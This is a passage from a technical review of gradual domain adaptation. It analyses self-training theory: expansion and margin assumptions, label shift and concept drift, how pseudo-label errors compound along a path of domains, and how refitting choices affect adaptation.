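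Both conditions are tied to simple shapes. A more general approach asks whether each class hangs together. Wei, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *Theoretical Analysis of Self-Training with Deep Networks on Unlabeled Data*, call two inputs neighbours if small changes to each, such as a slight crop or a little noise, can make them coincide. A class $P_i$ satisfies $(a, c)$-expansion if

$$P_i(\mathcal{N}(V)) \ge \min\{c\,P_i(V),\, 1\} \quad \text{for every set } V \text{ with } P_i(V) \le a,$$

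where $\mathcal{N}(V)$ is the set $V$ together with all its neighbours. In other words, if we take any small part of the class and add its neighbours, it grows by at least a factor of $c$. A class with an isolated clump containing 5% of its examples fails this test, since the clump has no neighbours outside itself. Separation then means that few inputs have a small change that would put them in a different class. The share of such inputs must be less than a small number $\mu$ (a different quantity from the Gaussian centre).

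The training procedure in this theory fits the pseudo-labels and also penalises the model for giving different labels to neighbours. A mislabelled patch inside a class borders on many correctly labelled examples, so it costs less to correct the patch than to keep a boundary around it. The theorem requires the old model to mislabel less than a third of every class, and an expansion factor $c$ above 3, which cannot count for more than one divided by the worst class's share of errors. The new model's error is then at most

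$$\frac{2}{c-1}\,\mathrm{Err}_{\text{old}} + \frac{2c}{c-1}\,\mu.$$

If the old model gets 10% of each class wrong and $c$ is 6, the new error is at most 4% plus $2.4\mu$. A step can therefore be defined as small, without using distances, if the old model still labels more than two thirds of each class correctly. Many examples can cross the boundary under this definition, as long as the class is well connected, whereas the margin argument allows none to cross.

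The gap between the classes can also be very narrow. Wei and colleagues give an example with Gaussian classes in $d$ dimensions, scaled so that a typical example is about 1 from its centre. The centres need to be only about $\sqrt{\log d}/\sqrt{d}$ apart, up to a constant factor. In 10,000 dimensions this is about 0.03, while two examples of the same class are typically 1.4 apart, so a method that grouped examples by distance would not separate the classes. Expansion is a general assumption, but nobody can check it on a dataset, because it holds for the whole population and not for a sample, whose members are too far apart to be neighbours. To test whether it is plausible, Wei and colleagues used an image generator that could produce unlimited pictures. When they searched everything the generator could produce, they found correctly classified neighbours for typical misclassified pictures.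 The nearest pictures in a sample of 100,000 were much further away.

*A Theory of Label Propagation for Subpopulation Shift* (Cai, Gao and colleagues, 2021) relaxes the requirement that a whole class be connected. A class can consist of many separate subpopulations, as dogs consist of breeds. Expansion only has to hold within each subpopulation, with its source and target examples pooled. The original model can be wrong on the entire target, as long as in each source subpopulation it predicts the correct label more often than any other, by a margin $\gamma$. The target error is at most $\max\big(\frac{c+1}{c-1}, 3\big) \cdot 8r\mu/\gamma$, where $r$ limits how much any subpopulation's share can grow from source to target. The constants are large enough that the bound is 10% even with $c = 1.5$, $r = 2$, $\gamma = 0.8$ and $\mu = 0.001$.

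When the source and target parts of a subpopulation are not connected, unlabelled data from intermediate domains can connect them. Cai and colleagues pool this data and ignore its order, so their method requires the subpopulations to remain disjoint in the pool. A region that belongs to one class early on and to another class later would connect the two. This happens when handwritten digits are rotated through 180 degrees, because a six ends up looking like a nine, and the pooled sixes and nines form one connected ring. A model that takes small steps through the data in order can still tell them apart, since at any one moment they occupy different regions.

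### Clusters that merge, swap, split or appear

When two clusters merge, the change is visible in the unlabelled data because two dense regions become one. If the classes are equally common and overlap completely, every classifier is wrong half the time, so the classes are not apart in any sense. After the clusters separate again, the unlabelled data can't show which class is which, as in the earlier example of two clusters that meet at zero. Wei and colleagues build this limit into their measure of error for learning without labels, which scores a classifier after the best renaming of its classes. With two classes, one reliable label from either cluster is enough to identify both. It may be sensible to infer that clusters approaching each other at a steady speed probably passed through each other instead of bouncing back, but none of these theories supports that inference because none makes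 assumptions about speed.

Two clusters can also exchange places without meeting, by circling each other. Suppose they are on opposite sides of a midpoint, each at a distance $L$ from it. After half a turn, the inputs look exactly as they did at the start, but every label has changed, and the intermediate domains show how it happened. The condition of Kumar and colleagues limits each step to $L/4$, a turn of about 14 degrees, so half a turn takes 13 steps. Saberi, Najafi and colleagues (2024), in *Gradual Domain Adaptation via Manifold-Constrained Distributionally Robust Optimization*, allow steps of $L/3$, which reduces the number to 10. They explain that the limit prevents the two Gaussians from swapping, after which tracking them would be impossible. Matching each cluster to the nearest earlier one works for any turn of less than 90 degrees per step, so with unlimited data three steps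 would be enough. If the exchange happens entirely between two observations, the unlabelled data can't reveal it, and the only protection is to collect data more often.

Saberi and colleagues also use a joint distance, which scores each plan by the average distance moved plus a penalty $\lambda$ for each change of label. Changing every label in place gives a complete swap with a score of only $\lambda$, so a swap counts as a permissible step if $\lambda$ is less than $L/3$. The theorem is stated for every $\lambda \ge 0$, but this can't be right for a low $\lambda$ once $L$ exceeds about $3.5\sigma$. The error bound is then below one half, which no classifier can achieve on both the original and swapped arrangements.

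A class that splits in two is less of a problem if the split is gradual. Each example moves a short distance, so the unlabelled data show which part of the cluster each half came from, and each half inherits that part's label. The model may still be unable to separate the classes. Suppose the positives divide and end up on both sides of the negatives, with a quarter of all examples at −2, half at 0 and a quarter at 2. The best linear classifier now gets 25% wrong, although the correct labels were recoverable at every step. Saberi and colleagues exclude such splits in their more general theory by requiring the map that carries each class to the next domain to be almost a pure shift, stretching or squeezing no direction by more than a small factor.

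A cluster with no predecessor is worse, because the unlabelled data show that it exists but not whether it is a new variety of a known class or an unknown class. The model labels it by the side of the boundary it falls on. Cai and colleagues exclude this case, because a subpopulation with no source examples would make their growth limit $r$ infinite. The mixed digit domains described above have this problem, since their tilted images form new clusters with no predecessors.

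Whether a cluster has a predecessor can depend on how the model represents its inputs. Cai and colleagues tested this on an image benchmark whose source and target contain different subclasses of the same 30 categories. They started from a network trained without labels to place similar images close together. A model fine-tuned on the source alone scored 56.7% on the target, and one that also learned to give consistent labels to altered versions of the same image scored 72.6%. Two methods that try to make the source and target look alike scored 61.0% and 64.0%. Subclasses that don't overlap in pixels may therefore be close together in a good representation. If the category itself is new, no representation can provide its label. *Locality-aware Private Class Identification for Domain Adaptation with Extreme Label Shift* (2026) derives error bounds for source and target domains with different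 sets of classes, but its term for within-class shift covers only the shared classes.

### Changing class proportions

Label shift is a change in how common each class is. Kumar and colleagues assume that it doesn't happen, but their proof needs only a small change to allow it. If $r$ is the largest factor by which any class has grown since the last domain, the same steps show that the old model's error on the new domain is at most

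$$\frac{r}{1 - \rho R} \times \text{its ramp loss on the old domain}.$$

With fixed proportions, $r$ is 1. If a class grows from 5% to 50% in one step, $r$ is 10, but if it grows by the same factor in each of ten steps, $r$ is about 1.26. A larger $r$ does not affect a model with zero loss, as the margin argument would suggest. The guarantee disappears only when a class returns after being absent, because $r$ is then infinite.

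Unlabelled data can often reveal label shift. If the clusters are well separated and stay roughly in place, counting the examples in each one gives the new class proportions. The data can be ambiguous if the classes may also change shape. Suppose half of the examples are positives at point A and half are negatives at point B, and later 70% of the inputs are at A. Either positives are now more common, or two fifths of the negatives have moved to A. The inputs are the same in both cases, but the correct labels differ for a fifth of them. Limiting how far any example can move rules out the second explanation if A and B are far enough apart, while assuming fixed proportions rules out the first. An operator who wrongly assumes fixed proportions will therefore conclude that negatives have moved to A, even though the data could have revealed the label shift.

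Methods that use transport plans to carry labels from old examples to new ones can make this mistake automatically. A plan that must use up all the probability on both sides has to match a fifth of all examples, all of them now at A, with old negatives at B. According to *Disentangling Marginal Capacity from Geometry in Optimal-Transport Label Transfer* (2026), the usual response to such a mismatch is unbalanced transport, which doesn't require every example to be fully matched. *Rethinking the Flow-Based Gradual Domain Adaptation* builds its intermediate domains with unbalanced transport, but it adopts the field's standard assumptions without discussing when they hold and doesn't claim that the unbalanced version is better. *OT Score* (2025) instead weights the source classes by target proportions estimated from pseudo-labels. It acknowledges that unreliable pseudo-labels can bias these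 estimates, and the estimates matter most when the shift has made the pseudo-labels unreliable.

The closest formal relaxation is called relaxed label shift. *Addressing Label Shift in Distributed Learning via Entropy Regularization* (2025) uses a definition from earlier work, in which the proportions can change freely while the distribution of each class moves by at most $\epsilon$:

$$\max_y \mathcal{D}\big(p_{\text{train}}(x \mid y),\, p_{\text{test}}(x \mid y)\big) \le \epsilon.$$

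This has the same form as the per-class distance of Kumar and colleagues, without the fixed proportions. The paper applies it to a single change between training and test data, not to a sequence of changes. Real data may not satisfy it. The experimenters judged by eye that two versions of a standard image collection, gathered years apart, probably differed by more than a small $\epsilon$, so they simulated the shift by altering test images.

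Wang, Li and Zhao don't assume fixed class proportions, because their joint distance already covers changes in the labels. But this distance grows when the proportions change, even if the change does no harm. If the share of positives rises from 50% to 70%, a fifth of the probability has to change its label, which adds at least 0.4 to $W_1$. If the clusters are well separated and haven't moved, the old model would still label every example correctly.

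### When the labels change and the inputs do not

Concept drift can occur without any change in the distribution of inputs. If a medical body lowers the blood pressure at which it diagnoses hypertension, some readings immediately get a new label, but the distribution of readings stays the same.

The joint distance does not exclude such drift. If 5% of the inputs change label at each step, every step has a $W_1$ of at most 0.1, but after twenty steps every label could be different, and a model that learned from the inputs alone would be wrong about all of them. The conditions of Kumar and colleagues do exclude it, but only because they require both a small step and separated classes. A small step is not enough, because when the diagnostic threshold moves by one unit, each class also moves by only about one unit. Separation rules out the drift because a moving threshold changes labels only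 for readings close to it, and separated classes have few of these. If readings are spread evenly across the threshold, the classes are not separated. An operator can therefore look for a gap in the data around the current boundary. If there isn't one, a shift in the labelling rule could go unnoticed.

Several recent papers rule out concept drift more directly, by assumption. A core assumption of *SWAT*, by Wang and colleagues, is that the probability of each label given the input is the same in all domains. Huang and colleagues assume the same for the model's internal representation of the input. This is stricter than the 2020 theory, which allows the labelling rule to change as the classes move. Clusters that circle each other satisfy the 2020 conditions but violate the stricter assumption, because the same point belongs to different classes at different times.

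Monitoring has the same limitation. *Incremental Uncertainty-aware Performance Monitoring with Active Labeling Intervention* (2025) presents a way to estimate a model's accuracy without labels under gradual shift. It uses transport plans between successive sets of inputs, interpreting them as the probability that a new example corresponds to each earlier one. These plans depend only on the inputs, so the estimate stays the same if the labels change but the inputs do not. The method can also request some labels, which could reveal the change.

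## How errors grow along the path

The margin argument works for any number of steps because no pseudo-label is ever wrong. A real source model makes some mistakes, and each refit then trains on the previous model's mistakes. Theoretical results on how fast these mistakes can multiply between source and target depend heavily on their assumptions about the data.

### One step

Kumar and colleagues start with a single step. Suppose a linear model, with a weight vector of length at most $R$, has an average ramp loss of $\alpha$ on the old domain. Every example then moves by at most $\rho$, where $\rho R < 1$, and the class proportions stay the same. Each score changes by at most $\rho R$, so the model can only misclassify an example in the new domain if its old score, counted as positive on the correct side, was $\rho R$ or less. Each such example had a ramp loss of at least $1 - \rho R$. If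 these examples make up a share $s$ of the data, they alone contribute $s(1 - \rho R)$ to the average loss, so

$$s \le \frac{\alpha}{1 - \rho R}.$$

This is the largest possible share of wrong pseudo-labels. If $\rho R$ is 0.5 and the old loss is 0.1%, at most 0.2% of the pseudo-labels are wrong. (The printed lemma has an extra factor of 2, which its proof does not need.)

Next comes the refit. Let $\alpha^*$ be the lowest ramp loss that any allowed classifier achieves on the new domain with the true labels. Changing one label changes an example's ramp loss by at most 1, so this best classifier has a loss of at most $\alpha^* + s$ on the pseudo-labels. The refitted model minimises the loss on the pseudo-labels, so it does at least as well. But its loss on the true labels is what matters, and switching back to them can add another $s$. With $n$ unlabelled examples, the new loss is therefore,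 with probability at least $1 - \delta$, at most

$$\frac{2}{1 - \rho R}\,\alpha + \alpha^* + \frac{4BR + \sqrt{2\log(2/\delta)}}{\sqrt{n}},$$

where $B$ is the typical distance of an input from the origin. The wrong labels count twice because they can do harm twice. They can pull the refit towards a worse classifier, and they can then make that classifier's mistakes look like correct predictions.

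The last term, which accounts for the finite sample, is large at realistic sample sizes. In the worked example with two points, $R$ is 1 and $B$ is about 1.4. With 2,000 unlabelled examples, the number in each portrait group, and a 5% chance of failure, the term is 19%. Reducing it to 0.1% would take about 70 million examples per domain.

### Many steps

Even with unlimited data, the bound grows quickly when applied step after step. The loss after each step is at most $\beta = 2/(1 - \rho R)$ times the previous loss, plus $\alpha^*$. Kumar and colleagues simplify the resulting sum to $\beta^{T+1}\alpha_0$, where $\alpha_0$ is the source loss and $T$ is the number of steps. The table gives both the sum and the simplified form for $\rho R = 0.5$, so that $\beta = 4$, and $\alpha_0 = \alpha^* = 0.1\%$.

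| Steps | Applying the one-step bound repeatedly | Simplified bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | 1.6% |
| 2 | 2.1% | 6.4% |
| 3 | 8.5% | 25.6% |
| 4 | 34.1% | over 100% |
| 5 | over 100% | over 100% |

The bound at least doubles with each step, however short, because $\beta$ is at least 2 for any $\rho$. Suppose the data must travel a total of 1.5 times the margin in equal steps. Ignoring $\alpha^*$, the bound is 64 times the source loss with either two or three steps, 105 times with four, and about 5,200 times with ten. The bound is therefore best when the path has about as few steps as possible, given that each must be shorter than the margin.

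In the 2020 experiments, error grew much more slowly than the bound allows. On the rotated digits, it rose from between 2% and 3% on held-out source images to 12% on the target after 21 steps. That is about half a percentage point per step or, if the growth was exponential, a factor of about 1.08 per step, compared with 2 or more in the bound. On the portraits, error rose from 2% to 16% in eight steps, and the same calculation gives a factor of about 1.3 per step. Errors at the two ends of a path do not show whether the growth was linear or exponential.

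### How exponential growth can happen

Errors grew slowly in two experiments, but Kumar and colleagues construct a case in which they grow exponentially. The data have one input coordinate, a margin of 1 and two equally common classes. The negatives stay at −10, and the model's boundary is at 0. Positives slightly to the left of the boundary make up 1% of all examples, and the model mislabels them. The other positives are at 1. In one step, a small group of these moves from 1 to a point between 0 and 1. In the next, the group crosses the boundary and is mislabelled too. Then a larger group starts the same move. A boundary at −5 would classify every example correctly, with zero loss, in every domain.

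Self-training never finds that boundary because the refit treats the mislabelled examples as negatives, which keeps the old boundary in place. Moving the boundary to the left would give the group at the waypoint a full margin, but it would also contradict the mislabelled group's pseudo-labels. As long as the group at the waypoint is not too large by comparison, keeping the old boundary gives a lower loss. The number of positives that can cross without causing a correction is therefore proportional to the number already wrong, so the errors grow exponentially.

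The published version puts the mislabelled group at −0.1 and the waypoint at 0.5, and the error rises from 1% to 16.5% in ten steps. This increase happens only if the refit stops at the nearest local minimum of the loss. In the first step, keeping the boundary at 0 gives a loss of 1.15%, while moving it to −0.5 gives a loss of 1% and classifies everything correctly, so an exact refit would correct the model immediately.

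The example also works with exact refits if we put the mislabelled group at −0.5 and the waypoint at 0.4, and make each new group 0.8 times the size of the mislabelled one. If the mislabelled share is $e$, keeping the boundary at 0 now gives a loss of $0.98e$, while moving it far enough left to classify everything correctly gives a loss of $e$. The longest move is 0.9, still less than the margin.

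| Steps taken | Error, published positions and inexact refit | Error, adjusted positions and exact refit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 2 | 1.5% | 1.8% |
| 4 | 2.5% | 3.2% |
| 6 | 4.5% | 5.8% |
| 8 | 8.5% | 10.5% |
| 10 | 16.5% | 18.9% |

Kumar and colleagues call their analysis tight because of this example. The example shows that error can grow exponentially, but only by a factor of at most about 1.4 per step, far below the bound's $\beta$, which is 5 for steps of 0.6 and 20 for steps of 0.9. The example also doesn't show that self-training is worse than leaving the model alone, because the boundary never moves and an unadapted source model would make the same mistakes.

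### When errors stop compounding

Self-training can increase the loss even when the data do not shift. In another example from Kumar and colleagues, 1% of the examples are positives at 0, just on the wrong side of the boundary. A slightly smaller group of positives is at 1, and all other examples are far away. The group at 0 gets negative pseudo-labels. The two groups would have to be 2 apart for both to have a full margin, so the refit gives a full margin only to the larger group. This moves the boundary right to 1, and the ramp loss rises from 1% to almost 2%.

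Without drift, this damage cannot compound. Kumar and colleagues prove that the loss after $T$ rounds on an unchanging distribution is at most $\alpha_0(T+1)$, so a source loss of 1% can grow to at most 11% after ten rounds. The proof tracks the average ramp loss of $|w \cdot x + b|$, which ignores labels and measures how much of the data is close to the boundary. Refitting can't raise this quantity, because the old model is one of the candidates. Each round adds at most this quantity to the true loss, and it starts at $\alpha_0$ or less. With drift, the bound no longer holds, because new examples can arrive near the boundary and raise this quantity, as each new group of positives does in the exponential example.

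In the Gaussian analysis, a starting error disappears altogether. The best weight vector is the unit vector pointing towards the positive centre $\mu_t$. The centre's distance from zero is always at least four times the distance it moves in any step, so the best vector changes by at most 1/4 per step. If the old weight vector is within 1/4 of the old best vector, it is within 1/2 of the new one, and so within the algorithm's search radius.

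The last step is to prove that the new optimum is the only minimum within reach. Consider another weight vector of the same length, and reflect every input in the line halfway between this vector and the optimum. The reflection swaps the losses of the two vectors. In each pair of mirror images, the data are denser at the point where the optimum has the lower loss, so the optimum has the lower average loss. A source model that is 14 degrees off is therefore exactly right after one step and stays right for any number of steps.

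When the classes are Gaussian, the shape of the unlabelled data determines where the boundary goes. In the exponential example, small groups of points can separate from their class and move independently, which cannot happen in a Gaussian class.

The result depends on several idealisations. The classes are equally common, have the same spread in every direction, and are placed symmetrically around a known midpoint. The unlabelled data are unlimited, and the algorithm finds the exact minimum within its search radius. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge they have not shown that self-training reaches this minimum. Their Gaussian experiment, with uneven class spreads and limited data, suggests that the method can tolerate some departure from these conditions.

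### A linear bound

With their joint distance in place of $W_\infty$, Wang, Li and Zhao reach a bound that grows linearly with the number of steps. If $\varepsilon_0$ is the source loss and $\Delta$ is the average distance between neighbouring domains, the target loss is, leaving out logarithms and the terms for the probability of failure, at most

$$\varepsilon_0 + O\!\left(T\Delta + \frac{T}{\sqrt{n}} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{nT}}\right).$$

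The product $T\Delta$ is the path length. The second term comes from fitting to a finite sample at each step, and the third shrinks as the total number of examples grows.

The proof relies mainly on a lemma that any fixed classifier's loss changes by at most $C W_p$ between two domains, where $W_p$ is the Wasserstein distance between them. For the ramp loss and $R = 1$, $C$ is $\sqrt{2}$. A second result extends this to self-training by showing that the refitted model's loss on the new domain differs from the old model's loss on the old domain by at most a term of order $W_p$ plus a sampling error. Adding these differences along the path gives an error bound that grows linearly with the number of steps.

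The exponential example satisfies this bound because each new error adds to the path length. A positive example that crosses the boundary travels 1.5 in two steps. Over ten steps, 17.9% of all examples cross, so the path length in $W_1$ is 0.27. Multiplying by $\sqrt{2}$ and adding the initial 1% gives a limit of 39%, above the actual error of 18.9%. The path length grows by more with each step because more examples move.

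The next table compares the two bounds on the two constructed cases, assuming unlimited data and the constant $C$ from the lemma.

| Case | Gradual self-training | No adaptation | 2020 bound | 2022 bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two points, two steps of 2/3 | 0% | 100% | 0% | over 100% |
| Growing groups, ten steps | 18.9% | 18.9% | over 100% | 39% |

Neither bound is always better. In the first case, the whole distribution moves 4/3, so the linear bound is 189%, which is useless. The exponential bound is zero because it multiplies a loss of zero. Only the exponential bound captures the advantage of gradual self-training in that case.

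### Does the linear bound favour adapting?

The linear bound cannot show that gradual self-training is better than doing nothing. The lemma applies to any classifier, including the source model $h_0$ with no adaptation. Write $P_0$ and $P_T$ for the source and target. Applying the lemma once, directly from source to target, gives

$$\varepsilon_T(h_0) \;\le\; \varepsilon_0(h_0) + C\,W_p(P_0, P_T) \;\le\; \varepsilon_0(h_0) + C\,T\Delta.$$

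The second inequality holds because a path between two points is never shorter than the direct distance between them, as He and colleagues state in a proposition. The right-hand side contains only the first two terms of the bound for gradual self-training, which also includes sampling errors. The unadapted model therefore has a guarantee at least as good, without using any unlabelled data. Both papers present the linear bound as an exponential improvement on the 2020 bound for the same procedure, but a better guarantee for self-training is not evidence that self-training helps.

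The proof of the second result shows why the guarantees coincide. One step assumes that the refitted model gives the same output as the old one on every sampled input. This is true if the pseudo-labels are the old model's raw scores, because the old model then fits them perfectly. But with unlimited data, a refitted model that always agrees with the old one has learned nothing from the new domain, so the bound describes a classifier that stays the same while the data change.

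The assumption does not hold in general for hard pseudo-labels, which Wang, Li and Zhao treat as a small modification of the loss function. The earlier example without drift is a counterexample. The distance between the domains is zero and the data are unlimited, so the second result implies that self-training cannot change the loss, yet it almost doubles it. A proof that gradual self-training beats the source model has to use how refitting changes the boundary. The margin argument and the Gaussian analysis both do this, but they need stronger assumptions.

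### How many steps are best?

Wang, Li and Zhao also use their bound to derive an optimal number of steps. For steps of average length $\Delta$, they give it as being of the order of

$$\left(\frac{1}{1 + \Delta\sqrt{n}}\right)^{2/3}.$$

This expression is never more than 1. If the hidden constants are set to 1 and logarithms are ignored, the exact minimum of $T\Delta + T/\sqrt{n} + 1/\sqrt{nT}$ is at $T = \big(2 + 2\Delta\sqrt{n}\big)^{-2/3}$, which is at most 0.63. With 2,000 examples per domain and $\Delta = 0.1$, the minimum is at about 0.2 of a step.

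Wang, Li and Zhao recognise that such a path may not reach the target, so they require $T$ to be at least the source–target distance divided by the longest permitted average step. The formula then gives the smallest number of steps allowed. For example, if the target is at a distance of 1 and steps may average at most 0.1, it gives ten steps. The user supplies the permitted step length. If the user fixes the path length instead, the bound is again lowest at $T = 0.63$, which in practice means a single jump.

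Hidden constants can shift these figures, and hidden logarithms matter a great deal for neural networks. For a three-layer network, the last term of the bound becomes $\sqrt{(\log nT)^7/(nT)}$. Even with a constant of 1, this term exceeds 100% until the path contains about two billion examples, so the bound is not useful in practice for networks like those in the experiments.

The optimal number of steps, $T$, also depends on terms that the proof did not need to add. Wang, Li and Zhao first derive a simpler bound, $\varepsilon_0 + O(T\Delta + T/\sqrt{n})$, which rises with $T$. They look for another because experiments favour a moderately large $T$. The final bound has the same terms plus others that shrink as $T$ grows. Both are upper limits on the same loss, so the simpler bound is the stronger one, and it has no optimum at an intermediate $T$.

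Measured error often falls and then rises as the number of steps grows. Wang, Li and Zhao ran gradual self-training on rotated digits, brightened digits, portraits and forest cover, varying the number of steps, using three domain sizes and repeating each run 20 times. They report this pattern in target error for each size. But they kept the number of examples per domain fixed while adding domains, so longer paths also had more unlabelled data. The initial fall in error therefore combines the effects of shorter steps and more data.

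He and colleagues compared paths of different lengths using the same real data. They took four real intermediate domains, which leave five gaps along the path from source to target, and inserted zero to four artificial domains in each gap by interpolating between the network's internal representations of examples. This gave paths of 5 to 25 steps. The figures are accuracies averaged over five runs.

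| Steps | Rotated digits | Brightened digits | Portraits | Forest cover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 75.5 | 77.4 | 82.0 | 67.7 |
| 10 | 83.8 | 84.4 | 82.8 | 69.6 |
| 15 | 84.0 | 91.8 | 83.6 | 68.1 |
| 20 | 86.4 | 91.0 | 82.4 | 69.7 |
| 25 | 82.7 | 91.3 | 81.8 | 69.4 |

Shorter steps clearly improve accuracy on both digit datasets, but the later decline isn't clear on any of the four datasets. Accuracy on the rotated digits drops by 3.7 points at the end, but the 95% confidence intervals at 20 and 25 steps still touch. Accuracy on the brightened digits levels off. Accuracy on the portraits varies by less than two points, about the half-width of one confidence interval. In the 2020 experiments, gradual self-training also did no better or worse on the portraits with groups half the size and twice as many steps. On this evidence, having too few steps is a much greater risk than having somewhat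 too many.

He and colleagues repeat the formula for the optimum but concede that it is "still unclear what exact number should be chosen". They suggest trying several numbers and comparing the resulting models on target examples with highly confident pseudo-labels. This is risky in the cases that matter most, because in the two-point example the check would give direct self-training a perfect score. They add that their method is not very sensitive to the number of steps, and on most datasets in the table the choice between 10 and 25 makes little difference.

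### Limiting what the data can look like

Saberi and colleagues explain what determines whether errors compound or vanish. They study a different algorithm, which must know in advance which family of distributions the domains belong to. At each step, the algorithm pseudo-labels the new domain and restricts the result to the family. It then trains a classifier to do well on every member of the family within a certain distance, because the next domain will be among them.

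Their analysis uses a function $g(\eta)$, the worst error that the best such classifier can have on any member of the family within joint distance $\eta$. In this distance, each wrong label costs $\lambda$. If the current classifier mislabels a share $u$ of a domain, the pseudo-labelled version is at most $\lambda u$ from the truth. Restricting it to the family can add another $\lambda u$. The next domain is at most $\eta$ further on, so its error is at most

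$$u_{\text{next}} = g(2\lambda u + \eta).$$

Whether errors compound depends on the slope of $g$. With a slope of $1/(2\lambda)$ or more, each error produces at least one further error in the next step, and the bound can grow exponentially. With a smaller slope, earlier errors shrink with each step. Saberi and colleagues consider the case where $g(\eta)$ is at most $\eta/(3\lambda) + a$ for a constant $a$. Each step then passes on at most two thirds of the previous error, so less than 2% of a starting error is left after ten steps. The total error stays below $3a + \eta/\lambda$, however long the path. For $a = 1\%$, $\lambda = 0.5$ and $\eta = 0.01$, the limit is 5%.

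The older results fit the same pattern. The 2020 recursion multiplies the error by at least 2 at each step, so it doesn't rule out growth. In the expansion theory of Wei and colleagues, the factor is $2/(c-1)$, which is below 1 when the expansion factor $c$ is above 3. In that case, the total error levels off if each step of drift adds a limited number of new errors.

For two Gaussian classes with spread $\sigma$ and centres at distance $L$ from their midpoint, Saberi and colleagues show that $g$ is at most $e^{-L^2/(18\sigma^2)}$ for steps of up to $L/3$. This bound does not depend on the previous error, so it does not grow along the path. It can be far above the lowest possible error, although they describe it as close. At $L = 5\sigma$, the bound is 25%, while the best classifier gets fewer than one example in a million wrong.

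They also conclude that the error grows exponentially without the restriction to Gaussians, but their formulas do not support so strong a claim. They prove that $g$ grows at least as fast as the square root of the distance. The square root is steep near zero but flattens out, and by their own criterion such a function need not make errors compound. Their stated bound for this case also approaches a fixed ceiling as the number of steps increases. The result does show that knowing the family gives a much better guarantee.

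For that guarantee to hold with finite samples, Saberi and colleagues require centres at least $11\sigma$ from the midpoint and $d \log T/\epsilon^4$ unlabelled examples per domain, where $d$ is the number of dimensions and $\epsilon$ is a chosen precision. With 100 dimensions, 20 steps and $\epsilon = 0.1$, this is about three million examples per domain, and the error bound is 24%, even though the classes almost never overlap.

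Their one experiment used handwritten digits rotated through 60 degrees in steps of 15, with 4,200 images per step. They tested each model on the domain after the one it had been trained for. Their method beat gradual self-training by eight points on the last domain. Its training perturbations used a network component designed for geometric transformations of images, such as rotation. Some of the advantage may therefore come from this built-in support for the kind of shift in the test, which gradual self-training lacked.

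## Why the refitting rule matters

Gradual self-training helps only if refitting changes the model, which is not guaranteed because the old model already matches its own pseudo-labels. Whether the boundary moves depends on the limit on the weights, the form of the labels and the loss function. Kumar and colleagues show with a short proof or counterexample how each of these can go wrong.

### Refits that change nothing

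Without a limit on its weights, a linear model can reach zero loss just by scaling them up, as the classifier (0, 3) did in the two-point example. This works whenever no unlabelled example has a score of exactly zero. If the smallest absolute score is $m < 1$, multiplying $w$ and $b$ by $1/m$ raises every absolute score to at least 1 without moving the boundary. Keeping the old boundary is therefore always optimal, however many examples there are. Other boundaries may also be optimal, and the training algorithm determines which one the refit finds.

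Soft labels cause a stricter version of the same problem. A soft label is the model's own probability $p$ that an example is positive, instead of a definite +1 or −1. The usual loss for a new probability $p'$ is

$$-p \log p' - (1-p)\log(1-p').$$

When the old model's probability $p = 0.8$ is used as a soft label, the loss is 0.53 if the new model gives $p' = 0.7$, 0.50 if it gives 0.8 and 0.54 if it gives 0.9. (The formula in the paper omits the minus signs.) The loss is always lowest at $p' = p$, so the old model is optimal, and any other optimal model must give the data the same probabilities. Limiting the weights doesn't change this, because the old model already satisfies the limit. Turning 0.8 into a hard label of 1 changes the loss to $-\log p'$, which keeps falling as $p'$ rises, so refitting can change the model.

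### How distant mistakes can hold the boundary in place

The ramp loss is capped at 1, but the more common hinge loss, $\max(0, 1 - m)$, keeps rising as an example moves further onto the wrong side of the decision boundary. Kumar and colleagues' counterexample uses this difference. In one version, 99% of the examples are in two ordinary groups, with positives at $(\delta, 1)$ and negatives at $(-\delta, -1)$. The value of $\delta$ is 1 in the source, 1/3 in the intermediate domain and −1/3 in the target. The other 1% are outliers that never move, with positives at (−1/2, 99) and negatives at (1/2, −99). The starting classifier, (1, 0), uses only the first coordinate, and in the source it mislabels only the outliers.

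In the intermediate domain, the ordinary positives score only 1/3. Giving the second coordinate a small weight $w_2$ would raise the ordinary examples' margins by $w_2$ and reduce the average hinge loss by $0.99w_2$. But the outliers have the wrong pseudo-labels and are 99 times as far out, so the same change also adds $0.01 \times 99w_2 = 0.99w_2$ to the loss. The two effects cancel, and the refit stays at (1, 0). In the target domain, this classifier gets every example wrong, and refitting on its pseudo-labels doesn't correct it, even though (0, 1) has zero hinge loss in all three domains.

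With the ramp loss, the outliers together can add at most 1% to the average loss. The refit therefore restores the margin of the ordinary examples, for instance by moving to (0, 1), even though this contradicts the outliers' pseudo-labels. The refitted classifier then labels the whole target correctly.

The hinge loss fails here because of very distant errors, and the rarer these errors are, the further away they must be to cause this failure. At an error rate of 0.1%, the outliers must be about 999 from the centre, which can't happen with images whose pixel values have a fixed range. Kumar and colleagues add that the hinge loss tends to work better in practice because it is easier to minimise. Their networks used cross-entropy, which also has no upper limit, so their experiments do not test whether the ramp loss is better.

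### The matching tests of 2020

Their experiments do test the other two ingredients. The figures are accuracies on the target, averaged over five runs, with 90% confidence intervals.

| Refit during gradual self-training | Gaussian | Rotated digits | Portraits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard labels, with regularization | 99.3 ± 0.0 | 83.8 ± 2.5 | 82.6 ± 0.8 |
| Hard labels, no regularization | 84.6 ± 1.1 | 45.8 ± 2.5 | 76.5 ± 1.0 |
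| Soft labels, with regularization | 90.5 ± 1.9 | 44.1 ± 2.3 | 80.1 ± 1.8 |

To isolate the effect on refitting, Kumar and colleagues trained the source model without regularization, then switched regularization on or off for self-training. This is probably why the top row differs slightly from their main results. On the digits, removing either regularization or hard labels lowers accuracy by almost 40 points. On the portraits, removing regularization leaves accuracy close to the 75% of an unadapted model, but using soft labels lowers it by only 2.5 points and the confidence intervals just overlap, so the case for hard labels is much weaker on this real dataset.

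Neither change stopped adaptation completely. On the digits, the unregularized version still beat the unadapted model by about 14 points. Kumar and colleagues suggest that training a network by small gradient steps itself has a regularizing effect, which would favour some of the many optimal solutions over others.

The test may also overstate the value of regularization itself. In the networks, regularization meant dropout, which randomly disables some units during training, and batch normalization, which rescales internal values using the statistics of the current data. Batch normalization can adapt a model to new inputs on its own. Wang, Cao and colleagues report that, on corrupted photographs, a baseline that only recomputes these statistics cut the error from 43.5% to 20.4%. Because the 2020 test removed dropout and batch normalization together, it can't separate their effects.

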